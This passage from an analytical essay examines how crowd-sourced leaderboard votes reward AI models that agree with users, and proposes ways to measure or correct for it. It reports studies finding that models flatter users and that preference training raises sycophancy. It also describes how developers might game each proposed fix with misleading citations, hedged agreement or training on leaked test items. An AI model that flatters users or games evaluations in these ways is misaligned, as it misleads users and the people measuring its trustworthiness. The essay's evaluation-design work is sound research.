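Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that matching a user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of raters' choices. This seems to be a stronger result, but they didn't separate valid beliefs from invalid ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues re-examined the same dataset and found a gap of 10.6 points overall but only 3.4 for invalid claims about morals and relationships. They conclude that people's choices don't simply train models to flatter. Community Alignment's annotators showed almost no preference for agreement, but they may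 have approached the task differently from Arena's voters, who choose between answers to their own questions.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found a modest preference for sycophancy in blind comparisons. In the experiment, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four unnamed models at once and then ranked them. GPT-5.4 scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for sycophancy, which here included flattery as well as excessive agreement. More sycophantic models were more likely to be ranked first, with an odds ratio of 1.18 after controlling for length and other traits. An extra point of sycophancy went with 2.25 more points on a 100-point preference scale, compared with 4.88 for an extra point of specificity.

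Two of the four models had received extra training on people's earlier preferences, and participants rated them 4 to 6 points higher than the original model. They also scored half a point higher for sycophancy, which would account for roughly 1 of those points. As in the Arena analyses, nobody randomly varied the sycophancy, so some other feature of the answers could explain part of the link between sycophancy and ratings.

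### The case for leaving votes alone

Arena asks people which reply they prefer. If the tenant prefers A's reply, his vote answers that question correctly, and an analyst who removes the effect of agreement changes his answer. He may have wanted encouragement, as many people do, and a ranking of what people like should count that preference.

Deciding what to remove also takes judgement because, as Li and colleagues admit, what counts as a distortion is partly a matter of interpretation. On its own leaderboard, Scale AI found that people preferred answers that took longer to load, perhaps because the wait made the model seem more thoughtful. Correcting for loading time lowers the rank of slow models, which is unfair if they were slow because they reasoned for longer and gave better answers as a result. Removing the effect of all agreement would similarly penalise assistants for confirming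 what users had got right.

This is a good argument for keeping an uncorrected ranking, but not for using it as a guide to trustworthiness. Someone choosing an assistant to read a lease wants to know whether it reads leases correctly, which other people's preferences show only indirectly. Developers also train on preferences, and in Kirk and colleagues' experiment such training made models more sycophantic. A leaderboard could keep the votes as they are, call the result a ranking of preference, and publish other measures beside it.

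### Asking about trust separately

The simplest addition is a second question after the vote. Prolific's HUMAINE leaderboard already has one. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had people in Britain and the United States pick a subject and send the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. Participants then chose an overall winner and compared the models on four qualities, including "trust, ethics and safety".

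People declared a tie on trust in 65 per cent of comparisons, but an overall tie in only 10 per cent. So in at least 55 per cent of comparisons, they preferred one model overall without finding it more trustworthy. The rankings also differed, with Mistral's Magistral Medium among the leading models overall but twelfth for trust. Liking a model more overall therefore didn't determine how people answered about trust.

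Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become equally safe, or that people can't easily judge such qualities in an ordinary chat. The question also combined reliability with ethics and safety, and someone who had asked for a recipe might have had no opinion on any of them. The researchers recommend testing trust in conversations designed to bring it out.

The question takes the voter a few seconds, but because of the ties, a leaderboard would need about 2.6 times as many comparisons to get as many clear verdicts on trust as on the overall winner. Developers could raise their scores by making answers look reliable, for instance by adding citations, whether or not these supported the answer. The tenant would still say he trusted A more, because he thinks B misread his lease. Asking about a future task, as suggested earlier, might help him think beyond this one answer.

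### Correcting for unwarranted agreement

Arena could treat unwarranted agreement as one more feature in its formula:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz + δu)

Here u is 1 if only A endorses an unsound claim, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise, and δ is the advantage voters give an answer that endorses an unsound claim. An answer still gets full credit for agreeing with a sound claim. Arena has already added similar terms for position and shared company.

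However, this correction would remove only a small advantage. If voters choose the unwarranted agreement 55 per cent of the time, δ is about 0.21, or 37 points. Subtracting that returns the figure to 50 per cent, so A and B would tie on the tenant's question even though A was wrong. To put B ahead, Arena would have to subtract more than voters had added. The size of that penalty would be Arena's own decision about how much accuracy should count, and Arena should say so.

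A language model would have to assess which claims were sound in both answers to every prompt. Arena already uses language models to grade tone and agents' mistakes, so the computing is probably affordable. Experts would also have to check a sample, which would cost more. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, two graders agreed on whether an answer contained unwarranted agreement only 71 to 78 per cent of the time.

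Once developers knew roughly what the grader looked for, they could train a model to sympathise at length with the tenant, mention that many landlords keep deposits unfairly, and never quite say that the money is his. The correction would also miss any mistake the grader shares with the voter, and it couldn't settle the quarrel between the sisters.

### Adding questions with known answers

Leaderboard operators could measure the preference for agreement more directly by asking some voters questions with known answers. As in the crossed design, each voter would answer first, then choose between a correct reply and a wrong one. The informative votes would come from voters whose own answers were wrong.

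About 1,070 such votes would be enough to estimate the share who choose the wrong reply to within three percentage points. If people get 40 per cent of the questions wrong, collecting that many votes would take about 2,700 questions. Petrova and colleagues paid £9 an hour for sessions of about 15 minutes, or £2.25 each. At that rate, with five questions per session, pay for the whole test would be roughly £1,200. It would cost somewhat more in practice, because researchers learn less from several answers by one person than from the same number by different people.

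This would show how much voters reward agreement, but not which assistants gain votes from it. Arena could test that without voters by giving each assistant the same questions along with a user's wrong opinion, and counting how often the assistant corrects it.

If the questions leaked, developers could train on them, so Arena would have to keep writing new ones. Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of "How many 'r's are there in strawberry?" in three months of votes, and developers can easily prepare a model for such a well-known test. Voters could also look up the answers, and those who did would seem less drawn to agreement than they usually are.

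The test would miss much of what makes agreement attractive, because people with no stake in the answer to a quiz question may find it easier to accept that they were wrong. Paying people when the side they have been assigned turns out to be right, as in the experiment proposed earlier, would come closer to the situation of the tenant, who could lose a deposit.

### Letting other people vote

Arena could also show the two replies to people who didn't write the prompt. Members of its Discord community could once vote on videos made from other people's prompts, and Arena kept a separate ranking for votes by the prompts' authors. According to Arena's changelog, it ended this in March 2026, after the videos moved to its website, where only the author can vote.

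For text, the most useful result would be the difference between the two groups. Suppose 60 per cent of authors chose the reply that took their side, but only 45 per cent of outsiders chose the same reply. Up to 15 percentage points of the authors' support would then come from being the person agreed with, though some of that difference could come from authors knowing better than outsiders what they needed.

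This would cost far more than adding a question. HUMAINE collected about 24,000 comparisons, which at £2.25 each comes to about £54,000 in pay. Checking a lease might take an outsider as long as one of those sessions. The tenant's lease also has his name and address on it, so Arena would have to ask his permission or remove personal details first.

Someone who wanted a model to win could vote on many strangers' prompts and try to recognise the model by its style. Arena could make this harder by choosing at random which pairs each person sees and allowing each person one account, as Scale AI does with its verified users. Recruiting both tenants and landlords could balance the outsiders' own opinions, as could bridging, but neither could correct a mistake both groups share.

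### Asking again later

Two months after voting, the tenant might know that A was wrong. A leaderboard's operators could write to him then, remind him of both answers, and ask which one he would choose now.

Many people wouldn't reply. Even with payment, Kirk and colleagues recruited 530 of their original 1,500 participants for a second study two years after the first. Those who do reply to an unpaid message may be the people with the strongest feelings, such as tenants who lost a court fee. Arena would also have to keep contact details for people who may have come to the site to ask a single question. New models join its rankings several times a week, so a newer version may have replaced A by the time the results arrive.

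Some results arrive sooner. When Arena began ranking AI agents on longer tasks in June 2026, it took into account what users did next, such as downloading a file, trying again or expressing disapproval. Downloading a program is better evidence that it was useful than praising it. But disapproval, like a vote, can reflect disagreement with a correct answer. If the tenant complained about B's correct answer, B's score could fall unless Arena also checked the lease.

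An assistant could do well in a follow-up by being vague, since a statement like "It may be worth asking for the deposit back" can hardly turn out to be false. Luck would also affect the results. A landlord might return the money just to avoid an argument, and the tenant would conclude that A had read clause 14 correctly. Asking the tenant what the landlord or the court said about the clause would be more informative than asking whether he got his money back.
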